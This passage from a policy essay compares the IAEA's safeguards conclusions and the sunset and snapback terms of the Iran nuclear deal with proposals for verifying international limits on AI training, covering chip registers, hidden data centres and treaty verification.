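South Korea had received the broader conclusion despite an old breach, but its leftover material was under safeguards. Most of Iran's undeclared work was as old as South Korea's last experiments, but the Agency could not tell whether the material had been used up, mixed with declared stocks or kept "outside of Safeguards". Iran might therefore still have had undeclared uranium in 2025, even if it had ended the programme long before.

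### October 2023

The arms embargo and travel ban ended on schedule in October 2020. The United States had asked the Council to extend the embargo, and then tried to use snapback. Almost all the other members replied that the United States had given up the right to use snapback by leaving the deal.

The eight-year date came three years later, when Iran was not applying the protocol and the Agency still had questions about undeclared material. The UN restrictions on missiles and the asset freeze nevertheless applied "only until 18 October 2023", according to a United Nations (2023) report on the resolution.

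France, Germany and the United Kingdom had announced in September that they would not lift their own measures, because Iran had broken the deal's limits. The EU kept its embargoes on arms and missile technology. It also kept its sanctions on people and organisations involved in Iran's nuclear and missile work or linked to the Revolutionary Guards, including those that had just come off the UN list. The United Kingdom kept similar measures under its own law. The United States no longer considered itself bound by the deal, and Iran did not ratify the protocol.

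The measures that would end by default lapsed, while those that a government had to repeal stayed in force. A company in France still could not sell Iran missile parts, but a company in a country with no sanctions of its own could now do so without breaking a UN rule.

### Attacks, and the return of UN sanctions

On 12 June 2025 the Board found Iran in non-compliance with its safeguards agreement over the undeclared sites. It also found that the Agency could not verify that Iran had not diverted nuclear material. The same day, Iran told the Agency about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan, and inspectors arranged to visit it on 13 June.

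That morning Israel began bombing Iran, and on 22 June the United States struck three nuclear facilities. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) lists seven declared plants that held nuclear material and were damaged in the attacks. The Agency withdrew its inspectors for their safety. On 2 July Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation, although the safeguards agreement does not allow a State to suspend it.

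The resolution and its snapback procedure were due to expire at the ten-year date, 18 October 2025. On 28 August France, Germany and the United Kingdom started the 30-day snapback process. They offered to delay the deadline if Iran let inspectors back, accounted for its enriched uranium and resumed talks with the United States. On 9 September Iran and the Agency agreed in Cairo on how inspections could restart, but the three European countries were not satisfied. The Council failed to pass a resolution keeping the sanctions lifted, and the six earlier sanctions resolutions returned at the end of September, three weeks before they would have ended permanently. Iran, Russia and China reject their return as invalid.

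The restored resolutions require Iran to suspend all enrichment and reprocessing. They have no fixed end date, and the broader conclusion would no longer trigger any sanctions relief. The Security Council would have to vote to end the resolutions, and any permanent member could veto that.

On 20 November the Board adopted another resolution on Iran. Iran declared the Cairo agreement void the same day.

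### No conclusion on most of the enriched uranium

In January 2026 the Agency warned Iran in a letter that, without reports and access, it could not conclude that declared material had stayed in peaceful use. Iran replied that the attacks and continuing threats had made normal safeguards "legally untenable and materially impracticable". In February, satellite images showed regular traffic at the entrance to a tunnel complex at Isfahan where Iran had stored highly enriched uranium. The Agency asked to inspect the tunnels, and Iran refused.

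The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February, two days after a round of indirect American-Iranian talks that the Director General had attended. They killed the supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, and other senior officials, and inspections stopped once more.

As it had warned, the Agency drew its usual narrow conclusion in its report for 2025 only for the plants that the June attacks had not affected. It drew none for the declared material it had been unable to verify, including the highly enriched uranium, which it normally aims to check every month. The Agency estimated that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to as much as 60 per cent when the first attacks began. That amount contains up to about 265 kilograms of uranium-235, more than ten significant quantities.

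The Agency could no longer vouch even for nuclear material that its inspectors had once measured. Ten years earlier, the parties to the deal had hoped that it would eventually be able to vouch for all nuclear material and activities in Iran, declared or not.

On 10 June the Board adopted a resolution, by 21 votes to 3 with 10 abstentions, telling Iran to provide complete information on its nuclear material "without delay" and to let inspectors verify it. That month Iran and the United States signed a preliminary deal to end the war. The Agency's Director General, Rafael Grossi, expected his inspectors to visit the enrichment sites under the deal, but Iran said they could come only after a final agreement, according to the Associated Press' *UN nuclear boss says inspectors will visit Iran sites* (2026).

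They did not come, and on 9 September the Board voted by 23 to 3, with eight abstentions, to report Iran to the Security Council. Russia, China and Niger voted against. The Jerusalem Post's *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UNSC* notes that this was the first such report on Iran in 20 years. Russia and China can veto any action that might follow.

The Agency's latest report on Iran, dated 13 November 2026, describes little progress. Inspectors had visited the Bushehr power plant in September but had still not seen the bombed sites. The Agency did not know where the newly declared Isfahan plant was or whether it held nuclear material, and was "increasingly concerned" about it, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reports that the United States,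 Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" at the Board on 19 November.

Iran told the Agency that it could not discuss inspections while the American president was threatening further attacks on its nuclear facilities. It also complained of an American offer of up to $20 million for information about its nuclear programme, and stressed that the Agency must keep what it learns confidential, according to Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026). A government whose plants have been attacked twice has reason to worry about who will learn where its remaining uranium is. But this worry does not explain why Iran failed to answer the Agency's questions in the six years before the attacks. It also does not fully explain why, in the months before the Agency's June report, Iran gave no access to ten other plants that were not hit in the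 2025 attacks.

### How the fixed dates weakened the condition

Because of the words "whichever is earlier", failing to get the broader conclusion could not delay relief beyond the fixed date. Iran could wait for that date, or it could cooperate fully and perhaps get relief a few years sooner.

The reward for cooperating also shrank over time. By the time Iran stopped applying the protocol in February 2021, the arms embargo had ended and the missile restrictions had only 32 months left. Even if Iran had answered every question that spring, the Agency would have needed time to evaluate the whole country, so the conclusion might have ended the missile restrictions a year early or made no difference.

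The dates also reversed the burden of proof. Before a date arrived, Iran could end the restrictions only if the Agency was satisfied that Iran was hiding nothing. Once it arrived, they ended unless another party accused Iran of serious non-performance and brought back every old sanction at once. In October 2023 the European governments had strong grounds for such an accusation, but they feared the consequences and kept their own sanctions instead. A milder remedy, such as extending the missile restrictions for a year at a time, would have needed a new Council resolution, which Russia or China could have vetoed.

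However, this record is not a fair test of tying sanctions relief to the finding, because the United States withdrew before the Agency could reasonably have finished its evaluation, and Iran lost much of what it had been promised. If every party had stayed in the deal, the prospect of early relief might have encouraged Iran to explain the uranium particles found at Turquzabad. It might also have made no difference, since a truthful answer could have exposed an old violation.

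### The case for fixed dates

Iran had good reason to refuse to let sanctions continue until the IAEA reached the broader conclusion. The Secretariat has no deadline for reaching it, and even Morocco, which nobody suspected of seeking a weapon, waited a long time. Iran had to reduce its enrichment capacity and uranium stock at the start, so it would have made those cuts in exchange for relief that might never come.

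A State can also fail to get the conclusion for reasons outside its control, as Ukraine did. If the conclusion had been the only way for Iran to get sanctions lifted, another government that wanted the sanctions to last would have had a reason to obstruct the evaluation. For example, it could have kept making doubtful allegations, and the Agency would have had to consider each one. In the extreme case, an attack on a declared plant can prevent the Agency from verifying the material there for years.

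Fixed dates also let both sides plan. Iran's government could tell its critics at home that the restrictions were temporary, and the other governments had eight to ten years to see how Iran behaved and negotiate a further agreement. The dates were also conditional, because snapback remained available until the last day. The Europeans used it in 2025, after Iran had stopped cooperating, so Iran did not in the end benefit from waiting for the final date.

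These arguments justify an alternative to the broader conclusion, but that alternative did not have to be a date alone. The negotiators could also have required Iran to have ratified the additional protocol and to be applying it when each date arrived. Iran could have met that condition without waiting for the Agency's judgement. The missile restrictions and asset freeze would then have stayed in force in October 2023. Iran might have refused such a term in 2015, and after 2018 it would have objected that the United States had broken the deal first. Still, the condition would have been easy to check, and harder for an outside government to obstruct than an Agency evaluation.

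The deal's first round of sanctions relief broadly depended on steps that Iran could take and inspectors could confirm, and it was complete three months after Adoption Day.

### Pressure on the Agency

Other governments have little reason to fight over the conclusion when it leads only to fewer inspections. In Iran's case, one report from the Director General would have allowed foreign arms sales and ended the asset freeze, with no vote in the Board or the Council. Governments that wanted the deal to succeed would have had a reason to press the Secretariat to finish, while those that opposed it would have wanted every anomaly left unresolved. Both sides could have argued their case, because the procedure relies on the Secretariat's judgement of what counts as a concern.

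There is no public evidence that the Secretariat gave way to such pressure over Iran. It never drew the conclusion, and it kept asking about the undeclared sites while several governments were trying to save the deal. But Iran never came close enough to the conclusion for it to depend on a single remaining judgement, so the Agency has not faced the case where the pressure would be hardest to resist.

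The Board's handling of the case shows more plainly how diplomacy can affect timing. Under the Agency's statute, the Board must report non-compliance to the Security Council. It found Iran non-compliant in June 2025 but put off reporting it for 15 months. The UK government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026), a joint statement with France, Germany and the United States, says the delays were meant to give Iran time to change course. When the Board acted, Iran, Russia and China said the decision risked "politicizing" a technical matter, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026). In November, Iran's foreign ministry accused the Agency itself of one-sided reporting, according to Xinhua's *Iran says improved cooperation with IAEA unlikely under current circumstances* (2026).

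The Board consists of governments, so it is bound to weigh diplomacy, but the Secretariat is supposed to judge only the evidence. If governments believed it had adjusted a conclusion to rescue or wreck a deal, its conclusions would lose much of their value for every other State. The fixed dates for ending restrictions gave the Secretariat some protection, because a government that wanted relief for Iran could wait for those dates instead of trying to influence the evaluation. Snapback also helped, because governments, not the Agency's staff, had to decide whether Iran's conduct justified the return of sanctions.

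## What a finding of no undeclared AI training would rest on

No international agreement limits AI training yet, so nobody has had to decide whether a State is hiding a training run. But researchers have worked out in some detail how inspectors might look for one, and some started from the Agency's methods.

Developers train a model by running large amounts of data through it and adjusting its weights, the numbers that determine what it does. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) describes an agreement that would forbid training runs above a set number of arithmetic operations. Its parties would move all large groups of AI chips into monitored data centres and make sure that new chips went only there. They would also restrict research that could make the limit ineffective, such as work on training the same model with less compute. Running existing models would stay legal.

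### From nuclear material to chips

AI inspectors would mostly track advanced chips, much as nuclear inspectors track uranium and plutonium. Training a large model also takes data, software and skilled people, but as *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) points out, data centres and chips are the only input with "a notable physical footprint".

| Nuclear safeguards | Counterpart under an AI agreement |
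|---|---|
| Nuclear material | Advanced AI chips |
| Significant quantity | The limit on operations in a training run, or enough chips to exceed it within some months |
| Initial report and later accounts | A register of chips, with their owners and locations |
| Declared plants | Declared data centres |
| A plant's operating records | Logs of what the chips did, including each large training run |
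| Diversion of declared material | Registered chips leaving for an undeclared site |
| Undeclared work at a declared plant | A forbidden training run in a declared data centre |
| Undeclared material or plants | Chips or data centres missing from the declarations |
| Complementary access | Visits to places that might house undeclared chips |
| Material ready for a weapon | A trained model that exceeds the limit |

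Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, draws several of the same parallels and also compares power monitoring with environmental sampling. That last comparison is generous to power monitoring, because a power reading shows only that something is using electricity, whereas a laboratory can determine from a uranium particle how enriched the material is.

The Agency's method of listing a State's possible paths to weapon material would carry over fairly well. A State could try to obtain a forbidden model by:

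- training it in a declared data centre and misreporting the run or leaving it out;
- training it at an undeclared site, with chips taken from declared data centres or never registered;
- making chips in secret for such a site;
- obtaining a copy of a model that someone else trained.

### Checking what a State declares and what it leaves out

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) adapts a framework that the Agency uses. To confirm that a declaration is correct, inspectors would have to establish that the declared work took place as described and obeyed the rules. To confirm that it is complete, they would have to establish that declared data centres did no other large-scale work, the paper's term for thousands of high-end chips working for several months, and that the State had no large undeclared group of chips.

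A government that wants to cheat will look for the weakest of these four checks, so Baker and colleagues estimate that the overall chance of detection is about the same as the chance that the weakest check would detect a violation. If inspectors could audit declared data centres almost perfectly but had only a 20 per cent chance of finding a hidden one, they would have about a 20 per cent chance of catching a violator who knew this.

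Baker and colleagues propose six "layers", or largely independent ways of making the checks. Each could cover all four checks by itself if fully developed.

| Layer | How it would work | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chips | Chips keep signed records of their own work | Current chips are probably not secure enough |
| Network taps | Devices record data passing between chips, for comparison with the declared work | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
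| Sensors | Meters measure power use and similar signals, to test whether the declared work explains everything the chips did | Measurements are imprecise |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations in confidence | Success depends on how many people know, and how loyal they are |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | Some people lie well |
| National intelligence | Governments collect their own evidence | Other governments cannot easily check it |

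The chips themselves could provide records. A chip with secure boot starts only with approved software, and that software could sign a record of every job. A related feature, confidential computing, could let inspectors test a model without seeing its weights. The UK's AI Security Institute has piloted an early version of this with the developer Anthropic.

Such features would give inspectors the clearest view of what a chip had done, but they would have to withstand tampering by a government that owns the chip and can take it apart. According to Baker and colleagues, Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities discovered in 2024 in its own and its competitor AMD's versions of this technology. If inspectors could not trust existing chips, somebody would have to replace them. Replacing 4 million H100s, a widely used chip from the American company NVIDIA, would cost about $120 billion at $30,000 each.

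Network taps avoid part of this problem because engineers can design them for security and fit them to existing machines. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a way to record the data entering and leaving a group of AI chips, even if the two sides trust none of the same processors. The method supplies raw evidence of how the chips were used. Inspectors would still need other tools to check whether that use matched the declaration and complied with the rules.

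**Sensors and repeated work.** The sensor layer most resembles nuclear material accounting. Suppose a data centre runs 10,000 chips for 30 days, which makes 7.2 million chip-hours. Inspectors add up the chip-hours the declared jobs should have taken and subtract them from that total. With a 5 per cent margin of error, they could miss 360,000 chip-hours, or the work of 500 chips for the whole month. Across a million chips, they could miss the work of 50,000. Baker and colleagues accept that these methods suit an agreement that can tolerate a relatively small share of undeclared use.

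Inspectors would also have to check that the declared jobs were real. They could pick random segments of a training run, repeat them on computers that both sides trust and see whether the results match. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, call such computers "a tall order", because the inspected State would have to hand over code and weights that it may guard as closely as military secrets.

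The layers of verification that depend on people, such as interviews, need little new technology. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, Meta listed 529 to Llama 3 and Google DeepMind listed 1,254 to Gemini, not counting many of the people who built and maintained the data centres. A secret project could involve far fewer people, and it will need fewer still as AI systems take over more of the engineering. Interviews would also go beyond what the IAEA can demand under an additional protocol.

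Intelligence would probably matter even more than it did in North Korea. Baker and colleagues suggest that smaller countries could rely on the United States and China to expose each other's violations through intelligence, since each has a strong interest in catching the other. This would help to detect violations, but it would also revive the worry that several of the Agency's members had in 2012 about information from rivals, with much more at stake.

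The Agency relies on satellite images, searches for undeclared sites, cameras and checks of building design. Baker and colleagues treat these methods only as supplements to the six layers. They judge that a determined State could defeat any of these methods used alone, though the attempt might expose the State to a whistleblower or an intelligence service.

### How soon the measures could be ready

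Ansari sorts 20 hardware-level measures into monitoring, verification and enforcement, and rates each from deployable now to speculative. The table combines some of these ratings with estimates from Scher and Thiergart and from Avellar and Grunewald's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026). Avellar and Grunewald looked for checks the United States could introduce in about a year to enforce its chip export limits.

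| Measure | Readiness and estimated development time |
|---|---|
| Register of chip owners and locations | Under a year (Scher and Thiergart); near-term (Ansari) |
| Visits to count chips at declared data centres | Under a year (Scher and Thiergart); deployable now (Ansari) |
| Satellite images | Under a year (Scher and Thiergart) |
| Joint monitoring of data centre entrances | Under two years (Scher and Thiergart) |
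| Remote checks of a chip's location | Two to four years (Scher and Thiergart); about a year (Avellar and Grunewald) |
| Power monitoring | Deployable now for rough detection; near-term for identifying AI work (Ansari) |
| Seals and enclosures that show tampering | One to five years (Scher and Thiergart) |
| Meters inside chips that count operations | 18 months to four years to develop, then four years to spread widely (Ansari) |
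| Proof that a training run happened as declared | Needs research and development (Ansari) |
| Training that starts only with several governments' cryptographic approval | Speculative (Ansari) |

A remote location check measures how long a chip takes to answer a message from a server at a known place. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that answers within two milliseconds must be within 300 kilometres of the server. Ansari cites an estimate that such a system would cost less than a million dollars over several years. Avellar and Grunewald give a shorter development time than Scher and Thiergart, probably because their task is easier. They want to make smuggling more costly, whereas Scher and Thiergart assume that a well-funded government might take its own chips apart to defeat the check.

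Ansari's main finding is that the measures a treaty would need most tend to be the least developed. Meters inside chips might take six to eight years or more to develop and install. By then, governments may have lost some of their power to require them. That power depends on a few companies making nearly all advanced chips, and Ansari thinks it could weaken between about 2032 and 2036. AI tools might shorten the design work, but new chips would still need time to replace old ones.

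Scher and Thiergart reply that access can often substitute for technology. If governments let foreign inspectors count chips, install cameras and stay on site, an agreement could start with methods available now, much as the Agency started with seals, cameras and visits. But governments would have to open data centres that do some of their most secret work, and they might refuse.

Inspectors must also be sure that they are counting real chips. In 2026, US prosecutors charged three men linked to the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. According to the indictment, as Avellar and Grunewald describe it, inspectors were shown non-working replicas of servers that had already left. The dummy fuel assemblies in the Agency's glossary likewise serve to hide the removal of real ones. Avellar and Grunewald recommend that inspectors test whether the equipment works, look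 for tampered labels and check the identity of everyone who meets them.

### The example of a hidden data centre

If a State gathered 10,000 chips at an undeclared site and started a forbidden training run, inspectors' chances of noticing would depend first on where the State got the chips.

If the chips came from declared data centres, a random check could work well. Suppose the State has registered a million chips and 10,000 are missing. Inspectors who checked 230 registered chips at random would have about a 90 per cent chance of picking at least one missing chip. But if nobody had registered those 10,000 chips, inspectors could check all the registered ones and find nothing wrong. Iraq's undeclared uranium enrichment posed the same problem in 1991.

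The research group Epoch AI counted 20.2 million advanced AI chips worldwide. It traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them, but had identified the data centres that housed only 15 per cent of the total. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), who use these data in *How to Catch a GPU*, expect that further work could trace many of the other 4.5 million, leaving roughly a million unaccounted for. That would be enough for 100 sites like the one in the example.

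Inspectors would then have to look for signs of the site itself, or of the people and purchases behind it.

| Step | Signs that could reveal it |
|---|---|
| Acquire the chips | Sales records that do not match the register; registered chips missing from a count |
| Move them to the site | Shipping records; chips that fail a location check |
| Power and cool them | Satellite images of cooling equipment; electricity records |
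| Train the model | Whistleblowers; intercepted messages; well-known researchers who leave their usual work |
| Use the model | Scientific, military or economic advances that the declared computing cannot explain |

A site with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts, nearly all of which ends up as heat. It could fit in a building of about 2,000 square metres but would need cooling towers or large chillers, which few buildings of that size have. Koopmanschap and Barten report a test in which a computer program classifying satellite images recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four smaller ones. They warn that the 10-megawatt figure rests on this single analysis.

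Electricity records could support the images but would rarely be enough alone. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts worldwide, and smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines also use power day and night. If an inspectorate noticed a steady 10-megawatt load, found unusual cooling equipment in an image of the building and saw that the State had declared no data centre there, it would have good reason to ask for a visit.

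The visit could settle the matter quickly if inspectors arrived while the chips were still there. If the State had already moved them, inspectors would have little evidence of what the machines had done, because an empty computer hall contains no residue comparable to uranium particles.

Site size also matters because fewer chips take longer to reach the limit. The table assumes that each chip sustains 400 trillion operations per second, about 40 per cent of an H100's rated speed. Koopmanschap and Barten list four proposals that set an absolute limit on training: one at 10²⁴ operations, one at 10²⁵ and two at 10²⁷.

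| H100s at the site | Approximate power | Time to reach 10²⁴ | Time to reach 10²⁵ | Time to reach 10²⁷ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 megawatts | 7 hours | 3 days | 10 months |
| 10,000 | 10 megawatts | 3 days | 1 month | 8 years |
| 1,000 | 1 megawatt | 1 month | 10 months | 80 years |

A finding of no undeclared training is much harder to support under a strict limit than under a loose one. With a limit of 10²⁷, the site in the example would need eight years to break the agreement. A State that wanted to break it much sooner would need closer to 100,000 chips, and a site that large would be hard to hide. With a limit of 10²⁴, 1,000 chips would be enough within a month, and their cooling equipment would look much like a hospital's or a hotel's.

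Even for the larger sites, the evidence is weaker if the State is trying to hide them. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that nobody could rule out concealed sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s. They rate each detection method by the size of site it can find, but give no detection probability. Without one, a government could not work out how much a search that finds nothing should reassure it.

### Chips made before the register

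Scher and Thiergart argue that inspectors should mainly track chips and not rely on searches for secret data centres. They think searches might find sites with more than about 50,000 chips, but smaller ones would probably be too easy to hide.

New chips are comparatively easy to track. Fewer than 20 plants make the most advanced ones, according to Scher and Thiergart. Koopmanschap and Barten add that only three companies produce the fast memory these chips need, and that one company makes the most advanced machines for printing their circuits. Inspectors at these places could register each chip before it reached a customer.

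Millions of chips left the factory before any such register existed. A State joining the agreement would have to list the ones it already has, much as North Korea had to list its plutonium. Old chips leave no waste for a laboratory to analyse, so inspectors would depend on sales records, intelligence and people willing to talk. If they traced 99 per cent of the world's 20.2 million chips, about 200,000 would still be unaccounted for.

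Military computing adds to the difficulty. Barnett notes that governments may refuse to have chips in sensitive military data centres tracked, and that a State expecting an agreement might stockpile chips beforehand. A rule like the additional protocol's managed access might let inspectors count the chips in military data centres, but it would be much harder to use for checking what those chips had computed.

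Proponents reply that the problem is largest on the day an agreement starts. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that if inspectors register every new chip, they need to search for hidden ones only when States join. Barnett adds that relatively few large data centres hold most of the world's AI computing power. These are good reasons to start a register soon, since every year without one adds to the unregistered stock. But a hidden stock could become more dangerous even without growing if developers learned to train powerful models with fewer chips.

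### Lawful and forbidden work on the same machines

A data centre can run an approved chatbot in the morning and train a forbidden model in the afternoon on the same chips. Nuclear plants can also do both permitted and forbidden work, but that work changes material that inspectors can measure. A training run leaves the chips unchanged, and its important product is a computer file.

Computer programs can often tell AI training from other computing work by patterns of power use and data traffic. Ansari cites a test with 95 per cent accuracy across ten types of model. That test used cooperative data centres, and nobody has systematically tested such programs against an owner who wants to mislead them.

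Scher and Thiergart prefer to limit what the machines can do. Large training runs need fast connections between thousands of chips, while answering users' questions in text needs much less. Inspectors could divide a data centre into groups of, say, 128 chips, allow only slow connections between the groups, and use cameras and visits to check that nobody changed the cables. This would require no access to secret code and only minor changes to existing technology. However, the limits might also block some legal work, such as generating video, and new training methods that need less communication between groups might get around them.

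If no method satisfied both sides, they could switch the chips off and let inspectors confirm that they stayed off. Barnett calls this a last resort because it would also end the legal use of those chips. It would give inspectors very strong evidence about declared machines but none about hidden ones.

The boundary between training and use is also becoming less reliable. A model can perform better if it runs for longer on each problem, so Barnett and Ansari both warn that limiting training alone may not prevent dangerous capabilities. A finding of no undeclared training could be correct even if a State was using a permitted model in a way the agreement's drafters had feared.

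### Trained models are easy to copy

Inspectors can account for plutonium because it is always in one place at a time, whereas a trained model can be copied and kept in many places at once. Barnett puts the weights of the leading openly published models at around a terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. A model that took 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train can run on a small group of them.

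A State could let inspectors count every chip and still hold a forbidden model that it had trained before the agreement or copied from another country. Even if it offered to delete the model, it could hardly prove that no copy survived. A finding about chips and training could not cover such models, much as the IAEA's narrower conclusion does not cover undeclared material.

Barnett proposes preventing dangerous models from being trained at all, because containing them afterwards would mean monitoring even small groups of chips. That works only if the agreement comes early enough. For models that already exist, Scher and Thiergart suggest keeping the weights inside a few heavily guarded data centres and monitoring those closely. This might protect a model that one company still controls, but it cannot recover one that a developer has already published.

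### A limit that loses its meaning

Eight kilograms of plutonium will be as useful for a bomb in twenty years as they are today, but a limit on training becomes less protective each year because researchers keep finding ways to build equally capable models with fewer operations. Barnett cites estimates that the number of operations needed falls by a factor of 3 to 60 a year.

If a dangerous model needs 10²⁷ operations today, a developer could train an equally capable one with 10²⁴ operations after a little over six years at the slower rate, or less than two at the faster rate. In the table above, the larger training run takes 100,000 chips ten months, while the smaller takes 1,000 chips one month.

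*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes that an expert panel regularly test what new models can do and lower the limit when a model matches earlier performance with fewer operations. This would keep the rule covering the models it is meant to cover, but inspectors would have to search for ever smaller sites. It could also make the previous year's finding of no undeclared training less useful, because inspectors might have been looking for sites ten times larger than the new limit required.

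Baker and colleagues concede that no agreement could hold back a given level of capability indefinitely. They would use verification to monitor the most advanced models and gain time to understand new capabilities and build defences before those capabilities spread. On this view, a finding needs to be reliable for only a few years, which is much easier to achieve. The parties would also have to say in advance how they intend to use the time.

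Barnett would also slow the decline by restricting research that makes training more efficient. Such research needs far fewer chips than a large training run, as *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* points out, so a register of chips would be of little use in finding it. Inspectors would have to rely mainly on whistleblowers, intelligence and interviews. They could interview the researchers capable of this work, who are still relatively few, but AI systems that can do the research themselves would leave fewer people to interview.

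## Whether such a finding could justify easing limits on AI

Suppose inspectors overcame enough of these difficulties to report that they had found no sign of undeclared training in some State. Its government would probably ask what it gets in return. An argument for easing the limits, modelled on the broader conclusion, would go like this:

1. A verifier can become confident that a State is hiding nothing.
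2. The verifier can renew that confidence regularly, and withdraw it when the evidence no longer supports it.
3. States will accept such a finding from an international body.
4. If a State is keeping to the limits, that is a reason to relax them.

"Relax" could mean three different things, and the nuclear record is different for each.

| What easing would mean | Nuclear precedent | AI counterpart |
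|---|---|---|
| Fewer inspections | Integrated safeguards, in 71 States for 2024 | Fewer visits to declared data centres |
| Fewer penalties | Planned in the 2015 Iran deal, but Iran never received the conclusion | An end to sanctions, or to export controls on chips |
| Permission for the restricted activity | None | Training runs above the limit |

The Agency's finding that a State wasn't building a nuclear weapon has never gained that State permission to build one. The conclusion would not even have loosened the temporary limits on Iran's nuclear work.

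### Confidence that a State is hiding nothing

The arms control record gives this premise some support. According to *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023), the later nuclear verification systems, including those for the missile treaties between Washington and Moscow, had no known major failures. They detected the few known attempts at serious violations, such as the development of a banned type of missile. Earlier safeguards repeatedly missed undeclared nuclear plants, although in every known case the weapons programme was discovered or abandoned before it produced a weapon.

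A few successes are weak evidence, however. A system that caught only 70 per cent of violations would still have about a one-in-three chance of catching three in a row.

Supporters of AI limits argue that chips should be easier to track than nuclear equipment. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, notes that 6 to 59 manufacturers make each dual-use good on the nuclear suppliers' control list, while many steps in making AI chips depend on one to three companies.

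The most detailed draft treaty comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose researchers think that AI much smarter than humans could cause human extinction. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and monitor those above 10²². Any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s would have to be kept in a monitored facility. At 400 trillion operations per second per chip, 16 H100s would need about five years to reach the banned level, but only 18 days to reach the monitoring threshold.

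Under the draft, inspectors would therefore have to be confident that a State had no hidden group of more than 16 chips. This would be very demanding, given that Koopmanschap and Barten could not rule out hidden sites of 10,000 chips.

In *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an “IAEA for AI”*, Brundage calls this kind of difficulty the "last mile" problem. Brundage supports an international inspectorate and thinks it could keep track of the ten largest data centres and the ten most capable models, but that the top 100 would be much harder and the top 1,000 harder still. Inspectors might also be unable to tell whether a company had switched off a safety feature that was slowing its automated AI research.

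An AI agreement would also need stronger assurance from its findings than nuclear safeguards do. Scher and colleagues want to make sure that nobody builds a superintelligence even once. If 20 States had the means to train a forbidden model, and a clean result left each with an independent 1 per cent chance of doing so in secret, the chance that at least one was cheating would be about 18 per cent. Assurance that is good enough for deciding how often to count one country's spent fuel might be far too low for an AI agreement.

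### Keeping the finding up to date

The cases of Libya and Ukraine show that an international body can withdraw a favourable finding without accusing anyone.

The Agency's pace is a bigger problem, since even Japan waited about four years for its first broader conclusion. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) that the length of software tasks models can complete with a 50% success rate was doubling about every 3.6 months. If that continued for four years, models could complete tasks roughly 10,000 times as long.

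The comparison is somewhat unfair, because METR measured progress when no agreement was in force. If a treaty stopped large training runs and research into better methods, capabilities should change much more slowly while inspectors worked. A weaker agreement, with a high limit or no restrictions on research, would not give inspectors this advantage.

Even a renewed finding could soon be out of date. The Agency published its conclusions for 2025 in June 2026. At the rate METR measured, the length of tasks AI systems can complete would nearly triple between the end of a year and the following June.

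A State might also break the limits faster than a yearly review could react. Brundage recalls that the Iran deal aimed to keep Iran about a year away from having a nuclear weapon. With AI, Brundage thinks a dangerous change could conceivably take hours, minutes or even seconds, though it might take months. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) adds that detecting a forbidden training run only after somebody has copied the model provides "information, not a warning". Daley wants checks that work continuously during training.

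Scher and colleagues set short deadlines for this reason. A State that another party suspected of cheating would have 36 hours to acknowledge the concern and five days to explain. If the treaty's council ordered an inspection, the State would have to open the site within 24 hours. These deadlines should help when inspectors have a specific building to visit, but they would not shorten the search for sites that nobody suspects. A verifier could perhaps report every month on declared data centres and less often on the State as a whole, if it stated how old each judgement was.

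Withdrawing a finding helps only if governments can also undo what the finding allowed. Inspectors can return to a reactor, and the Security Council's sanctions on Iran came back in 2025. But a model trained in a year when a State had the finding would still exist after the State lost it, possibly in many copies. The power to withdraw the finding is therefore a real protection if easing limits means fewer inspections or penalties, but a poor one if it means permission to train models.

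### Whether the United States and China would accept it

States can agree on what an inspector has found and still disagree about what to do. The IAEA is widely accepted, and Belfield counts 178 of the 193 members of the United Nations among its members. Brundage observes that hardly anyone doubted its main conclusions about Iran, yet bombs were falling there anyway.

The United States and China, the two countries that lead in AI, cannot receive the broader conclusion because they are nuclear-weapon States. The IAEA's record therefore has no example of either country accepting such a finding about its whole territory.

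That obstacle comes from both countries' special status under the non-proliferation treaty. It would not arise under an AI agreement that bound them to the same limits as everyone else. If the agreement exempted them, the verifier could issue findings only about countries less able to train the most dangerous models.

Scher and colleagues expect the United States and China to rely mainly on their own intelligence. In the paper's draft treaty, each country runs its own verification effort, and the technical staff must pass everything they learn to both. The two countries are also the first members of the Executive Council, which acts only by consensus and must approve each inspection of a suspected site. Either country could therefore block an inspection on its own soil and, it seems, a ruling that it had broken the agreement.

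This may be the most that either government would accept, but the draft therefore provides no neutral judgement about the two most important parties. The United States and China would each decide whether it trusted the other, and other governments, such as Brazil's or Kenya's, would have to rely on their word. The Agency's Secretariat, by contrast, draws its conclusions without a vote by any government.

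Belfield thinks an international AI agency would more likely consist of American allies, without China. The reasons are general hostility between the United States and China, China's objections to American controls on chip exports, and fear of Chinese espionage. Such an agency might reassure its members about each other, but most of the mistrust is between them and China.

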